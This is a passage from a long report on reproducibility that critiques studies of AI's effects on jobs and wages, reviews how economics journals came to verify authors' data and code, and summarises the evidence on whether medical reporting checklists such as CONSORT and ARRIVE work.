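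The sensitivity tests show where the 8% estimate is weak. It depends on the two comparisons that end in 2026, while those that end in 2025 give 3% to 5%. Controlling for how much remote work an occupation already had cuts the estimate by a third to a half. Replacing the index with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, which GPT-4 produced before most of these job changes, gives a slightly larger fall. The models rated time savings and solo completion twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for cost, law and employers' readiness, but the regressions use only the second set of ratings. The researchers state that they have not run the regressions with the first set.

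### The Apollo white paper

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo Global Management sorted occupations by Anthropic's published measure of Claude use and compared their pay from 2015 to 2025. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment.

The text doesn't make clear what fell by 6.7%. If real pay in a job would have grown 2% in a year, a 6.7% decline in growth would mean it grew 1.87% instead. Elsewhere the study reports that wages grew 6.7 percentage points slower, which would mean pay fell 4.7%. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) uses this reading. But the study's equation has the level of pay on the left, so it estimates that average real pay in 2023–2025 was about 6.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Readers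 can work this out only because the paper includes the equation.

**The cut-off.** An occupation counts as exposed if it scores at least 0.5, meaning that people have used Claude for at least half its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 of the 321 occupations do. Information security analysts, at 0.49, are in the comparison group. Edlich and Slok rightly also tried cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pay effect shrank from the baseline of −6.7% to −1.9% and −1.7%. They write that the baseline "sits between these estimates", but it is larger than both.

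The three figures are also hard to reconcile. Seven of the 11 exposed occupations score above 0.6. The other four are database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. If the seven lost 1.7% and all 11 lost 6.7% on average, those four must have lost about 15%. But the paper's appendix shows their real pay falling by between 0.2% and 5.4% from 2022 to 2024.

A results table for separate groups of workers suggests an explanation. It gives an estimate for blue-collar jobs, although no blue-collar occupation scores above 0.12. A yes-or-no measure of exposure would count none of these workers as exposed, leaving nothing to estimate, so the regression may have used the score itself, from 0 to 1. In that case, 6.7% is the pay gap between a job that scores 1 and a job that scores 0, and no occupation scores above 0.75. The 11 exposed occupations average 0.63 and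 the rest 0.16, so the pay gap between the two groups would be about 0.47 × 6.7% = 3.1%. This is a guess, but an outsider could test it by running the regression once with the score and once with the yes-or-no measure.

The paper describes both the pay data and Anthropic's index as covering around 800 occupations with the same type of code, yet only 321 matched. According to the paper, only rare jobs are missing, because Anthropic leaves out occupations with little data to protect privacy. The paper lists the 321 matched occupations but not the unmatched ones. There should also be 3,531 yearly records (321 occupations over 11 years), but the regression has 3,296. US occupation codes changed during the period, which may account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain how the analysis handled the change.

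The regression controls for fixed differences between occupations and for anything that affected all of them in the same year. Edlich and Slok added no other controls, arguing that AI could itself change a variable such as the workforce's education. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't justify leaving out a job's education requirements or suitability for remote work as measured before 2023. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected the results.

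The study comes without code or year-by-year data, but its appendix lists each occupation's score and its change in employment and real pay from 2022 to 2024, which is enough for a rough check. Real pay fell by 0.9% on average in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% in the others, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. This doesn't refute the study's result, because the regression compares eight earlier years with three later ones and could pick up a longer decline.

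The simple average also treats all occupations as equally large. Customer service representatives make up almost half of the exposed workers, and their real pay rose 2.6%. Weighted by the number of workers, real pay in the exposed occupations rose by about 0.8%. Weighting matters here because the paper also estimates that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year. It calls this a conservative lower bound, but the estimate from the 0.4 cut-off would put the same workers' loss at about $8 billion.

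| Item | Mark | What an outsider can recompute today |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Partly | The meaning of the 6.7%, from the equation |
| Task taxonomy | Partly | The match between Anthropic's scores and the pay data, from public files |
| Capability assumption | Missing | Nothing from the paper |
| Tool list | Partly | Nothing; the product is Claude, with no model versions or dates of use |
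| Ratings | Partly | The sorting into exposed and other jobs, but not how Anthropic matched conversations to tasks |
| Data and code | Partly | Pay changes from 2022 to 2024 by hand; the regression after rebuilding the data |
| Sensitivity analysis | Partly | Other cut-offs, controls and exposure measures, after the same rebuilding |
| Funding | Partly | Nothing; both authors write for Apollo, which warns that it may hold investments at odds with their views |

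The capability row is the easiest to overlook. Edlich and Slok's measure is built partly on the *GPTs are GPTs* scores, although they present it as a record of actual use, in contrast to theoretical scores. The white paper therefore relies on an assumption from 2023 without stating it.

The paper also skips an obvious sensitivity test, because it never reruns the wage regression with any of the four other exposure measures it compares with Anthropic's index. Apollo's *AI Exposure* (2026), a note that the firm published three weeks before the paper, points out that there is no consensus on what exposure means. The paper's own comparison finds correlations of only 0.55 to 0.65 between Anthropic's index and the other four.

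### Which gaps stop a check

Most of the gaps in both studies only slow an outsider down. Apollo's inputs are all public, so a competent economist could probably rebuild the dataset in a few days. The missing code matters more if the rebuilt estimate differs, because the outsider can't tell whether the cause is a mistake, another way of joining the occupation codes, or the use of the score in place of the cut-off. A strict test of reproducibility needs the original files. Apollo could supply them with almost no effort, though its terms forbid copying the paper without written consent, and Slok (2026), in *AI Lowers Wages but Doesn't Cut Jobs*, announced the paper with a similar restriction.

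Three gaps in the Apollo paper do prevent outsiders from checking parts of it. They can't read the Claude conversations behind the scores. They can't tell from the disclaimer which investments Apollo holds. They also can't test the paper's main interpretation, that firms keep the gains from AI by holding down pay, because the paper contains no data on firms' output, profits or pay decisions.

The first study has no gap of this kind in its employment data, but there could be one in its ratings if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google withdraws a model. The saved ratings would then be the only record, and the replication package is on GitHub, not in a permanent repository.

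### A review of 28 studies

An audit takes hours, and most readers rely on somebody else's summary of the research. The advocacy group TechEquity reviewed the 28 publications it considered the most widely cited in news articles and opinion pieces. Its full review is *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), and its summary for the public is *AI & Jobs*.

It sorted the studies by conclusion. Thirteen find that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, 13 find it unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs, and two find that new jobs will offset any losses. More than half of the first group used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. The uncertain group tended to use more kinds of data and more cautious methods.

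TechEquity groups the data sources into government, AI companies and other companies. It warns that some of the most cited studies use only AI company data, and it wants more data from workers and from firms that adopt AI. The warning is sound, but the type of source doesn't reliably show how much outsiders can check. Both studies audited here combine government data on jobs or pay with material from AI companies, yet one is far easier to recompute than the other.

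Press citations are a reasonable basis for studying what the public hears, but they don't give a representative sample of the research. The selection also casts some doubt on the group's claim that people are less likely to have seen the uncertain studies in headlines, because those studies make up 13 of the 28 that the group chose for being widely cited. They may still get less coverage than the other 15, but showing that would take a count of citations for each study.

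Its account of exposure is also imprecise. It says researchers asked whether AI could do a task at least as well as an expert, but the *GPTs are GPTs* rubric is based on whether AI saves the worker time. As an example of AI models judging their own abilities, it cites a study in which Claude sorted users' conversations by task, which is different from rating what Claude can do.

TechEquity campaigns on the subject, and the summary ends with a call to action. The organization objects that studies can't separate AI from other reasons for layoffs, but it also states that many layoffs blamed on AI had nothing to do with machines replacing workers. Supporting the second claim would require separating them too. The earnings calls and financial filings TechEquity cites could support the claim for particular companies, but they couldn't show how common such cases are.

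TechEquity lists the 28 studies, so readers can check how it sorted them. Two people could each read all 28, assign them to the three groups without seeing TechEquity's answers, and report how often they agree. TechEquity's judgment that the most rigorous studies are the most uncertain needs a stricter test, in which one person grades the methods without seeing the conclusions. Otherwise, a grader who doubts forecasts of large job losses may mark down the methods behind them.

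## How economics journals came to check data and code

Anyone who audits a published study can only use the material its authors made available. Journals can require authors to share more, and economists have long wanted them to. In the first issue of Econometrica, in 1933, Ragnar Frisch promised that the journal would normally publish the raw data behind its statistical articles, so that others could criticize and extend them. In 2019, after several failed schemes, the American Economic Association (AEA) began running its authors' code before publication.

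### Competition, then requests

In 1975 the economist Edgar Feige warned in the Journal of Political Economy that journals favored statistically significant results and seldom published reanalyses, so false findings would accumulate. He wanted journals to require a full account of data and procedures. The editors thought this too expensive and relied on competition instead. They opened a section called "Confirmations and Contradictions" for short reanalyses and charged no submission fee for them.

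Hardly anyone used it. Sabet (2023), in *Reproducibility and Data Policy for Small (Open) Journals*, counts six notes between 1976 and 1999, five of them from before 1987. Reanalysis takes a lot of work without the original files and earns researchers little credit. Colleagues may see it as unimaginative, or as an attack on the original author.

From 1982, the editors of the Journal of Money, Credit and Banking asked authors for their data and programs and offered these to any reader who wanted them. William Dewald, who edited the journal until 1983, then spent two years with two colleagues collecting the files and rerunning the studies. Before the policy, about 34% of authors supplied something. Afterwards, according to *Check the numbers* (2009), the journal wrote to 92 authors, of whom 75 replied and 68 (74%) sent data or code. These authors had known since submission that the request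 would come, but one had lost or destroyed the data while the paper was still under review.

Of the first 54 sets of files that arrived, only eight were complete enough to attempt a reproduction. The most common problem was that authors had not said exactly where their data came from. Later writers disagree about how many of the eight worked. Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, count four without major issues, and Sabet counts five. Dewald, Thursby and Anderson (1986), in *Replication in Empirical Economics*, concluded that inadvertent errors in published articles were common. They also noticed that authors found their own mistakes while assembling the files, so a sharing rule can help even if nobody opens them.

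The policy did not survive a change of editors. The new team dropped it and threw away the floppy disks.

### Archives that nobody checked

The journal started again in 1996 with an online archive. Authors now had to deposit data and code or "persuade the editor that doing so is infeasible". In *Lessons from the JMCB Archive*, McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006) found that most authors had not complied. Of 186 relevant articles, 62 had both data and code in the archive, and the team could reproduce the results of 14. The editors then adopted a few new procedures but ignored most of the team's recommendations. McCullough later found, in *Got Replicability?*, that the new procedures weren't working either.

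Dewald had meanwhile moved to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where he set up an archive for the bank's Review and had staff verify each article before publication, much as journals do now, two decades on. But when outsiders tried to reproduce 125 of the Review's articles from 1993 to 2003 that had files, they succeeded with only nine. My guess is that staff could ask an author at the bank what a variable meant, so they may have confirmed results without making sure that the files were clear enough for a stranger to use ten years later.

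The American Economic Review began requiring authors to submit data and code because two economists had tried to reproduce the articles in a single issue and succeeded with only one. Ben Bernanke, then the editor, announced the requirement in 2004. The American Economic Association's *Previous AEA Data and Code Availability Policies* dates the rule from 2005, and it stayed in force until July 2019. Other leading journals copied it. For those 14 years the journals posted the files, but nobody systematically ran the code.

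Several teams have measured what posting data and code achieved. Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, took 67 macroeconomics papers published in 13 journals between 2008 and 2013. They set a low bar for success. If a paper estimated that a dollar of government spending raises output by two dollars, for example, any figure above one dollar counted. Without help from the papers' authors, they reproduced 22 of the 67. With that help, and excluding papers that used confidential data or software Chang and Li didn't own, they reproduced 29 of 59.

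Their comparison of journals with and without a rule requiring files is more useful than the totals. Excluding papers with confidential data, they obtained files for 29 of 35 papers whose journals required them and for 11 of 26 papers whose journals did not. The replication success rate was 59% with a rule and 21% without. Editors evidently did not enforce the rule for the six papers that lacked required files.

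*The Reproducibility of Economics Research* (Herbert, Kingi and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of the AEA's posting rule. Undergraduates tried to reproduce articles in the American Economic Journal: Applied Economics from their published files, and were told not to contact the authors. Of 303 articles, 98 were excluded because they relied on confidential or proprietary data. Among 162 attempts on articles with open data, 68 (42%) fully succeeded and another 69 (43%) partly succeeded. Successful attempts often needed complicated changes to the code. Herbert and colleagues call posting policies necessary but not sufficient. They also found that reproducible papers earn no extra citations, so authors have little selfish reason to tidy their files.

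Fišar and colleagues collect similar results from elsewhere:

| What outsiders tried to rerun | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| 9 American Economic Review articles from 2006–2008 with sufficient files | 5 |
| 203 economics studies from 2016 without restricted data | 37%, or 14% starting from the raw data |
| 1,008 hypothesis tests in finance | 52% exactly and 11% with small differences |

### Running the code before publication

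In 2018 the American Economic Association appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor. A new data and code policy took effect in July 2019, and that September his laboratory at Cornell University began running authors' code. The important change was that the check now falls between conditional and final acceptance, when authors have a strong incentive to cooperate because they still need the journal's final approval.

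The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, the laboratory's manual for its student staff, sets out the steps:

1. An editor conditionally accepts the paper. The authors deposit their replication package, usually in the AEA's own repository, and fill in a form about the data and code.
2. A supervisor assigns the case to a student, taking into account the software, the difficulty and any urgency, for example if an author is soon up for tenure.
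3. The student writes a preliminary report on whether the README is clear enough, whether the laboratory can get all the data, and whether it has the software and computing power to run the code.
4. The student runs the code. This almost always involves some debugging. If there is too much, the package goes back to the authors with a list of what failed.
5. The student compares every table and figure with the manuscript. The numbers must match to the last decimal unless the README warns that they won't and explains why.
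6. The data editor accepts the package, accepts it with small changes, or asks for substantial changes and another round. If the problems cast doubt on the findings, the paper can go back to the journal's editor or referees. That is extremely rare, and as of 2024 it had never ended in a final rejection.

AI ratings can change from run to run, so for a study that uses them, the student would have to start from the deposited ratings to pass step 5.

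The manual describes the student as the first reader of a README meant ultimately for future researchers. The student therefore works mainly from the package, and the authors have to fix problems in the package itself, which the St. Louis scheme apparently didn't ensure.

These checks can take months. The economist Arthur Seibold submitted a paper to the American Economic Review in July 2019 and received conditional acceptance in June 2020. He sent the replication package in August, the data editor asked for revisions in October, and final acceptance came in December. He had to spend a week at the German state pension fund, which held the data, to rerun everything. While there, he found a small error in his results and reported it, as authors had in the 1980s. Because the data were confidential, the laboratory read his package but did not run it.

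### Students, hours and money

Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*, explain how undergraduates can check data and code. Applicants need some experience with statistical software but no particular degree. Students train on three cases. The first is a fake article with one table, whose code fails because the author didn't mention an add-on it needs. The second is a real article with some of its code missing. The third uses confidential Scandinavian records, and students must judge from the documents alone whether the authors have accounted for all their data.

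The AEA Data Editor has received about 2,791 manuscripts since 2018 and written 4,470 reports on them, an average of 1.6 per manuscript. The Data Editor's laboratory now handles about 400 articles a year. In all, 201 undergraduates have worked there, each after about 20 hours of training. The shorter articles in the association's Papers and Proceedings get only a cursory review.

This checking is cheap by research standards. In early 2022 students earned $13.45 an hour for at most ten hours a week in term, and 15 to 20 of them worked on cases in a typical week. Twenty students working ten hours a week all year would cost about $140,000, or roughly $350 an article. This estimate leaves out supervisors, graduate students, extra summer hours, and the computing time and tuition waivers that Cornell contributes.

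Even so, the data editor expects the AEA to cut the budget in the coming years. The money also can't support checks at other journals. About ten data editors in economics and management meet every month to coordinate, and nobody funds the meeting.

### What outsiders found afterwards

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who rerun published studies, has tested articles from the journals with the strictest rules. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Small teams reran the original files and then tried other reasonable analyses. Over 85% of the published claims were reproducible. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant with the same sign. The median effect was 99% of its original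 size.

The share of significant estimates that survived depended on what the teams changed. It was 45% when they altered the outcome variable, for example by turning a scale into a yes-or-no measure, and 64% when they changed the sample. More experienced teams found less robustness, so a group made up only of experienced teams would probably have reported a figure below 72%.

The same team found that the share of articles in these journals with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to close to 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor in that period, much of the increase came within a year of the appointment.

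They warn that their sample is selective and may give an optimistic upper bound, because all 12 journals require data and code, most check them, and the teams tended to pick articles with public data. The paper puts the share of packages with raw data and cleaning code at about 30% in one place and 45% in another. In many cases, then, "reproducible" means that the final part of the analysis runs, starting from a dataset the authors had already cleaned. For a study of AI and employment, that part would begin after the researchers had applied the crosswalk, set the task weights and dropped occupations.

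Management Science, a leading business journal, is a useful comparison because it checks less. Since 2019 its volunteer editors have checked that packages are complete and tried to run the code, but they don't compare the output with the article. Fišar and colleagues recruited 733 reviewers, who spent more than 6,500 hours on nearly 500 packages. Where reviewers had the data and the necessary software and hardware, they fully or largely reproduced over 95% of articles under the new policy. Across all articles under the policy, the share was 68%, mostly because 29% of articles used at least some data that the reviewers couldn't get. Before the policy, only 12% of articles came with files, which authors provided voluntarily, and reviewers could at least largely reproduce 55% of those articles.

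### The SCORE project

Most research doesn't appear in journals like these. SCORE, a project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, sampled articles published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals across the social and behavioral sciences. Nature published SCORE's main results in April 2026, in the same issue as the 110-article study.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 articles. They searched online, then emailed the authors, and obtained data for 24%. Analysts tested 143 articles, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They reproduced 54% precisely, meaning that every statistic matched, and 74% at least approximately, within 15% of the original effects. These figures were 77% and 91% when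 authors had shared both data and code, and 11% and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

That last pair suggests that naming a public source may not be enough. An outsider would have to rebuild the Apollo wage study's dataset in this way.

Journals' sharing requirements made a large difference to what analysts could find. The breakdown below is from the accepted manuscript, whose overall totals differ slightly from the published ones.

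| Journal's policy at the time | Articles with data available | Precisely reproduced, of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 16% | 40% |
| Data | 88% | 71% |
| Data and code | 66% | 72% |
| Data and code, with a check before publication | 100% | 65% |

Miske and colleagues call the evidence in the last column only suggestive. Also, most of the journals with rules were in economics and political science, where authors may share more even without rules.

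SCORE also tested whether findings held up under independent reanalysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect size within a narrow margin, and 57% did within a margin four times as wide. The analysts' conclusions matched more often, with 74% agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or nothing clear, and 2% finding the opposite.

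The hardest test was collecting new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 articles, using samples that should nearly always have been large enough to detect an effect of the original size. They found a significant result in the same direction for 55% of claims, or 49% when each article counted equally. The new effects were less than half as large on average, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

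SCORE was originally meant to test whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate. Groups of people were right about three-quarters of the time, but none of the three automated methods worked consistently.

### Did the check matter, or just the rule?

A rule clearly helps. Fewer than a fifth of articles in SCORE had available data when the journal asked for nothing, and Chang and Li saw the success rate nearly triple where files were compulsory. The harder question is what a check adds to a rule that already exists. These are the most relevant tests:

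| Journal and years | Before publication | Reproduced by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Journal of Money, Credit and Banking, 1996–2002 | No effective check | 23% of articles with files |
| American Economic Journal: Applied Economics, 2009–2018 | Cursory look | 42% fully, 85% at least partly |
| Management Science, since 2019 | Editors check for completeness and try the code | 95% fully or largely, where reviewers had what they needed |
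| 12 leading journals, 2022–2023 | Nine run the code and compare results | 85% |

The figures appear to rise with the amount of checking, but the gain from checking is uncertain because the teams used different definitions. The 85% in the last row is about double the 42% but no higher than the other 85%. The true gain is probably in between, since "partly" covered articles whose results couldn't all be reproduced. The last row also includes three journals that run no checks, the Quarterly Journal of Economics, the Journal of Political Economy and the American Political Science Review, so its figure can't isolate the effect of checking.

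The SCORE results don't settle whether checks help. Articles from journals that checked did slightly worse than those from journals that only required sharing, but only two of the 62 journals (3%) ran checks in 2018. By mid-2025, 19% did, so repeating the study could be much more informative.

The most direct evidence comes from Joan Llull, the data editor of the Econometric Society, who said in July 2023 that before verification about 60% of submitted packages would not reproduce their results, even though their authors knew someone would run the code. The AEA's 1.6 reports per manuscript also suggest that many packages fail the first time. An experienced outsider could fix some of these failures, such as a wrong file path, in minutes. Others, such as a missing program, cannot be fixed once the author has moved on.

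There is similar evidence from political science. *Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI-assisted workflow to rerun 384 studies from three top journals and found that 29.6% were fully reproducible before the journals adopted a set of transparency rules and 79.8% afterwards. Among studies with an accessible replication package, the rate was 94.4%. The paper credits the combination of verification and compulsory archiving, but its before-and-after design can't separate their effects.

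I think the evidence shows that someone has to open the package while the author still needs the journal's approval. Every scheme that relied on a rule or on goodwill without this check left a large share of articles that nobody could rerun. There is much less evidence that comparing every number to the last decimal adds much once a journal has made sure that the package is complete and runs. Management Science makes only this basic check, and its results are excellent, at least for articles with open data. A journal with a thousand papers could test whether comparing the numbers helps by randomly assigning packages to one kind of check or the other and having outsiders rerun them all a few years later.

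### What a code check cannot see

Data editors check whether the code produces the numbers in the article, not whether the code is correct. Code with errors can therefore pass. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of their 110 studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software. They think the true share is higher, since many packages leave out the raw data or the cleaning code. Not every error changed a conclusion, but the serious ones included large-scale duplication of observations and a treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations.

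The invented study of four occupations shows how easily this can happen. The correct estimate was a loss of 4 percentage points. Suppose a line of code swaps the occupation codes for copywriters and electricians, so that the exposed group consists of claims clerks and electricians. Its employment falls from 200,000 to 189,000, or 5.5%, while employment in the other two occupations falls from 200,000 to 195,000, or 2.5%. The paper therefore reports a loss of 3 points. A student runs the code, gets the same 3 points and approves the package.

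A check also does not test whether the authors' choices were sound. The AEA had been running authors' code for several years when the American Economic Review retracted a 2022 article, about a year after publication. Critics had found an error in the submitted code and shown that the main results were sensitive to reasonable alternative specifications. Vilhuber and colleagues concede that packages "may be reproducible, but wrong". They argue that a complete package makes such problems much easier for others to find, and the speed of that retraction supports their argument.

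Private data are a bigger obstacle for research on AI and work. About a third of the articles in two of these samples used data that outsiders couldn't get, and payroll records and chatbot logs are data of that kind. If the authors can't lend the data editor a private copy, the editor can only read documents, as happened with Seibold.

Finally, the check comes late. Seibold's package reached the data editor 13 months after he first submitted the paper. Most of the exposure studies and company reports discussed so far have not been through a journal that runs code.

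## Reporting checklists in medicine: what changed when journals asked for them

Running authors' code takes staff and computers. Medical journals have long tried a cheaper method, a reporting checklist that lists the facts each paper must state. Readers need these facts to judge whether a study is sound, though the checklist doesn't test that itself. Researchers have run randomized trials of the checklists, so there is better evidence in medicine than in economics on whether asking for disclosure works.

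### How CONSORT was made

The best-known checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers trials that assign patients to treatments at random. Trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors first published it in 1996 and have revised it three times. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, describe how they made the latest version:

1. They collected published criticism of the 2010 list and research on bias in trials, and drew up possible changes.
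2. They ran a Delphi survey, in which a large panel rates proposals over several rounds. In the first round, 317 people rated how far they agreed with including each item, and 290 were still taking part in the third. Most were statisticians or other specialists in methods, but the panel included 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives.
3. Thirty invited experts discussed the results for two days. They held anonymous polls where opinions differed but set no threshold for agreement, unlike the makers of GUIDE-LLM.
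4. A smaller group spent two days on the wording and sent the draft back to the experts.
5. The team published the list with a companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives the reason for each item and examples of good reporting.

The new list has 30 items. The team added seven, including items on how researchers assessed harms and handled missing data, and on the authors' conflicts of interest. A new section on open science covers where readers can find the trial's registration, protocol, analysis plan, data and code.

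The companion paper is useful because authors often think they have covered an item when they haven't. Many write only that a trial was "double-blind", which could mean that the patients, the doctors or the people measuring the results didn't know which treatment each patient received. CONSORT requires them to say who didn't know. In an exposure study, "We used O\*NET" is similarly incomplete.

When a journal requires a checklist, authors usually enter the page on which they report each item. Some papers also state that the authors followed CONSORT, as *Albumin Replacement Therapy in Septic Shock* (2026) does.

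### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't on 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and five of those differences were statistically significant.

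Among single items, the largest significant difference was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enroll patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. For example, if 30% of trials in other journals did so, about 54% would in endorsing journals.

None of the 50 evaluations that Turner and colleagues reviewed was a randomized trial, so the journals that endorsed CONSORT may just have been better edited. Three of the five reviewers also led the CONSORT group. "Endorsement" could mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors, and the reviewers couldn't tell which editors checked for compliance. The evidence for reporting guidelines more broadly is weaker. A review of nine of them reached no clear conclusion about endorsement, according to *Endorsements of five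 reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals of prominent publishers* (2024).

### Asking for a form that nobody checks

ARRIVE is a checklist for research on live animals, published in 2010. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested it at PLOS ONE, a journal that then published about 5,000 animal studies a year. They randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. For one group, editors asked authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist with page numbers. They handled the other group as usual. The authors didn't know about the experiment.

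The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one on 38 points. No paper in either group met all 38. The typical paper met 37% of the relevant points without the form and 39.5% with it. The only significant improvement was in describing how the animals were kept, which 52% of papers did without the form and 74% did with it.

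The trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single checklist item, so it could have missed smaller gains. The share of papers that explained their sample size, for instance, went from 3.5% to 7.5%. The form also kept papers in the editorial office longer, for a median of nine days instead of six.

The editors told authors that the form was compulsory, but they let a paper go forward if its authors ignored two requests, as happened with 31 of the 332 accepted papers. Nobody compared the completed forms with the papers.

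The Nature journals had more success with a ten-item checklist, which they made compulsory in May 2013 for life-science papers at the revision stage. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. It looks at whether animal studies reported on randomization, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. The share of Nature papers that covered all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16%, while in the other journals it stayed below 1%.

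Individual items improved much more. After the checklist, 63% to 68% of the Nature papers addressed each of randomization, blinding and sample size, compared with a tenth or fewer before. Authors could comply by writing that they had not used blinding, and many did. Only 23% reported using blinding, up from 4%. The checklist therefore did much more to reveal weaknesses in the studies than to remove them. The researchers didn't assign papers to the checklist at random, so other changes at Nature could explain part of the gain.

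Reporting can also remain far from complete years after a journal introduces a form. Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill (2026), in *The male default prevails in biomedical research*, read 513 papers that Nature published in 2025. Authors had to complete a reporting summary that covers the sex of people and animals, but 18% of the papers did not give the sex in either the summary or the paper itself. Of the papers that included both sexes, 45% gave no numbers for each sex.

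### COMPare and the journals' replies

A checklist item has little effect if editors don't object when authors ignore it. CONSORT, for example, requires researchers who change a trial's planned outcome to say so and give a reason. Suppose they planned to measure deaths after one year, found no difference, and reported shorter hospital stays instead. Unless they disclose the change, readers can't tell whether the result was planned or picked as the best of many.

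In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's website listed all five journals as endorsers. The team compared each of the 67 trials with its protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so.

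The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with a discrepancy. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Editors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published a critique of COMPare and warned readers against relying on its assessments |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 | Put both letters online and formally corrected one trial |
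| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 | Said the letters were vague, and that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the registries |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 | Published them after 150 days on average and gave no view of its own |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said that readers could compare the documents themselves |

The New England Journal also told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Its editors and JAMA's argued that they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed. The suggestion that readers could check for themselves was not very practical, since checking each trial took the team between one and seven hours.

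This is COMPare's own account of a bitter dispute, and the Annals editors had some fair points. They objected that registry entries can be vague or out of date, and COMPare itself found three conflicting sets of planned outcomes for one trial. But none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol from before it started, so outsiders could check the reported outcomes only against the registry. The 87% of trials that needed a letter also includes some that added or dropped only minor outcomes. More seriously, 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome.

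The team could find these omissions only because each trial had a public, dated plan. Without such a plan, a checklist can't show that researchers tried six exposure measures in an employment study and reported the one that gave the clearest result.

### What separated success from failure

Four randomized experiments and the study of the Nature journals tested different ways of getting authors to report more:

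| What researchers or editors did | Points covered | Who checked the paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked authors for the ARRIVE form | 38 | Nobody | One point improved |
| Gave authors a template to write in | A full guideline | Nobody before submission | 57% of points complete, 50% without it; not significant |
| Emailed peer reviewers a reminder | 10 | Reviewers, if they chose to | 69% complete, 67% without it; not significant |
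| Required a form at revision (Nature journals) | 10 | Editors | All four key points in 16% of papers, up from none |
| Sent authors an expert's requests | 8 | A trained researcher | 7.0 of 8 points complete, 5.7 without it |

The template trial is the weakest evidence. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) recruited 130 authors for *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* but received only 37 finished manuscripts. They note that an earlier writing tool helped students in a supervised session, while a web-based checklist tested with 46 journals made no difference.

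A short list is not enough by itself. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) reminded reviewers of only ten important points, and the published papers were hardly better. In a second trial, on papers describing plans for future trials, 46% of points were complete in both groups.

Someone has to compare the checklist with the paper. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested this at the journal BMJ Open in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked each manuscript for eight points and wrote specific requests, such as asking who exactly was blinded. The editor sent these to the authors with the reviewers' reports. The experiment had only 24 manuscripts, and the team had to assume scores for six that the journal rejected, so the size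 of the improvement in reporting is uncertain.

The check took 87 minutes per paper. At that rate, one person could check the roughly 400 articles that the American Economic Association's data editor handles each year in about 580 hours, or less than four months of full-time work. In *A survey exploring biomedical editors’ perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence*, 24 editors rated having trained staff do the checks as potentially the most effective option, though moderately hard to arrange. They thought the task went beyond a peer reviewer's role.

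None of these experiments isolated the effect of a penalty for leaving an item blank, so the best evidence is indirect. Baker, Lidster and colleagues (2014), in *Two Years Later*, found that journals weren't enforcing ARRIVE, but that most animal studies reported ethical approval, which few had done some years earlier. They attribute the increase to action by editors. At PLOS ONE, by contrast, authors faced no penalty for ignoring the form.

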